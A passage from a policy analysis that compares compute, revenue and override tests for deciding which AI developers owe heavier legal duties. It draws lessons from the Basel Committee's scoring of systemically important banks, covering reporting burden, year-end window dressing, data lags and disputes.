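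| DeepSeek, Moonshot | Yes | Not on the last compute estimates | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on testing |
| Z.ai | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mistral | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Thinking Machines | No | Very probably not | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on testing |
| Xiaomi | Unclear | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
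| Safe Superintelligence | Unclear | Very probably not | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on testing |

California's requirement that developers meet both the compute and revenue thresholds mainly corrects the errors of the revenue test. Nvidia and Xiaomi owe the heavier duties only if they have trained a model above 10^26 operations. The combined test still misclassifies DeepSeek and Moonshot, and it adds new omissions, since it would probably have left Anthropic out of the heavier tier in 2025.

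The "or" rule covers Meta whatever the size of its latest model, so the regulator doesn't need to know Meta's compute total. But it also covers Nvidia, and it would cover every supermarket chain with sales above $500 million unless the law first limited it to companies that train foundation models. It still doesn't reliably cover DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai.

Anthropic's 2026 test classifies the American companies best. GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations, is above the test's compute threshold but below California's. The test works less well for efficient developers, and would have missed V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 however much their developers spent. If later versions of these models passed 10^25 operations, coverage would depend on revenue and research figures that outsiders lack. Nvidia's coverage depends on whether selling chips to AI companies counts as earning money from AI.

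The cyber override adds Z.ai, but this is partly true by definition, because the same evidence put Z.ai on the list of developers that the law should cover. A fairer check is to judge each kind of override by the standard it does not use. A cyber override does not automatically cover DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are close to the frontier in general ability. An override based on the general index would cover both but miss Z.ai, and it would have stopped covering those two as soon as GPT-6 Astra raised the threshold. A legislature worried about several dangers would therefore need several overrides, with fixed thresholds rather than ones that move with the leading model.

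Most of the "unknown" entries come from missing data, and how much data a regulator needs depends partly on whether a rule joins its tests with "and" or "or". Under an "and" rule, one figure below its threshold shows that a company is exempt, which is why Thinking Machines is very probably outside California's heavier tier even though its compute is unknown. Showing that a company is covered requires every figure. Under an "or" rule, one figure above its threshold shows that a company is covered, and a regulator needs every figure only to show that it is exempt.

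### What a more complicated test costs

Bank supervisors have needed longer instructions over time to keep their score consistent. According to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, the reporting instructions grew from 29 pages for the end of 2012 to 59 pages for the end of 2025. Large banks' accounting departments already produce much of this information. An AI developer with 80 employees would have to start collecting comparable information, and might spend more on establishing whether it is covered than on the basic duties.

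The rules also differ in how easy they are to avoid. A developer must stay below every threshold to escape an "or" rule, but only one to escape an "and" rule, so under an "and" rule it can grow to any size while keeping its training runs at 9.9 × 10^25 operations. Scores can also be manipulated if they are measured on a single date. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports that banks were making sizeable changes to their positions around the end of the year, when supervisors collect the data. The Basel Committee responded by consulting on a switch to averages over the whole year, according to Finadium. An AI score that counted users on 31 December would invite the same behaviour, so it would be safer to use a yearly average from the start.

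Scores are hardest to predict when they are based on shares, because each score depends on everyone else's figures. The Basel Committee notes that correcting one bank's data changes the score of every bank in the sample. Similarly, if OpenAI's revenue doubled, every smaller developer's share would fall even if its own revenue stayed the same. Fixed scales, as in the invented example, avoid this problem but need updating as the industry grows.

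Scoring also takes time. The bank list of November 2025 used data from the end of 2024, about eleven months earlier. In eleven months at the recent pace, the leading AI models gain about 13 points on Epoch's index, more than the eight-point margin that separates developers near the frontier from the rest. The Basel Committee reviews its scoring method only every three years, a schedule that suits banks better than AI developers.

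Adding indicators also creates more grounds for dispute. If a developer near the cut-off has a 10% chance of a serious dispute over any one indicator, and the disputes are independent, it has a 34% chance of at least one dispute when there are four indicators. The weights are open to lobbying too, because no experiment can establish that revenue deserves 25% rather than 15%.

An override avoids most of this work because it leaves the ordinary test alone and requires a close look at only a few models. Disputes over it would be harder, though, because each would concern a named company and a contested test result. Under the bank rules, the Basel Committee demands a stronger justification when a home supervisor proposes lowering a bank's requirement than when it proposes raising it. An AI regulator could likewise ask for more evidence to release a developer than to add one. It could also publish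 the test results behind each decision and give the developer a date on which its duties begin. A long notice period would be fairer to the developer, but people could be using or downloading the model before the duties took effect.
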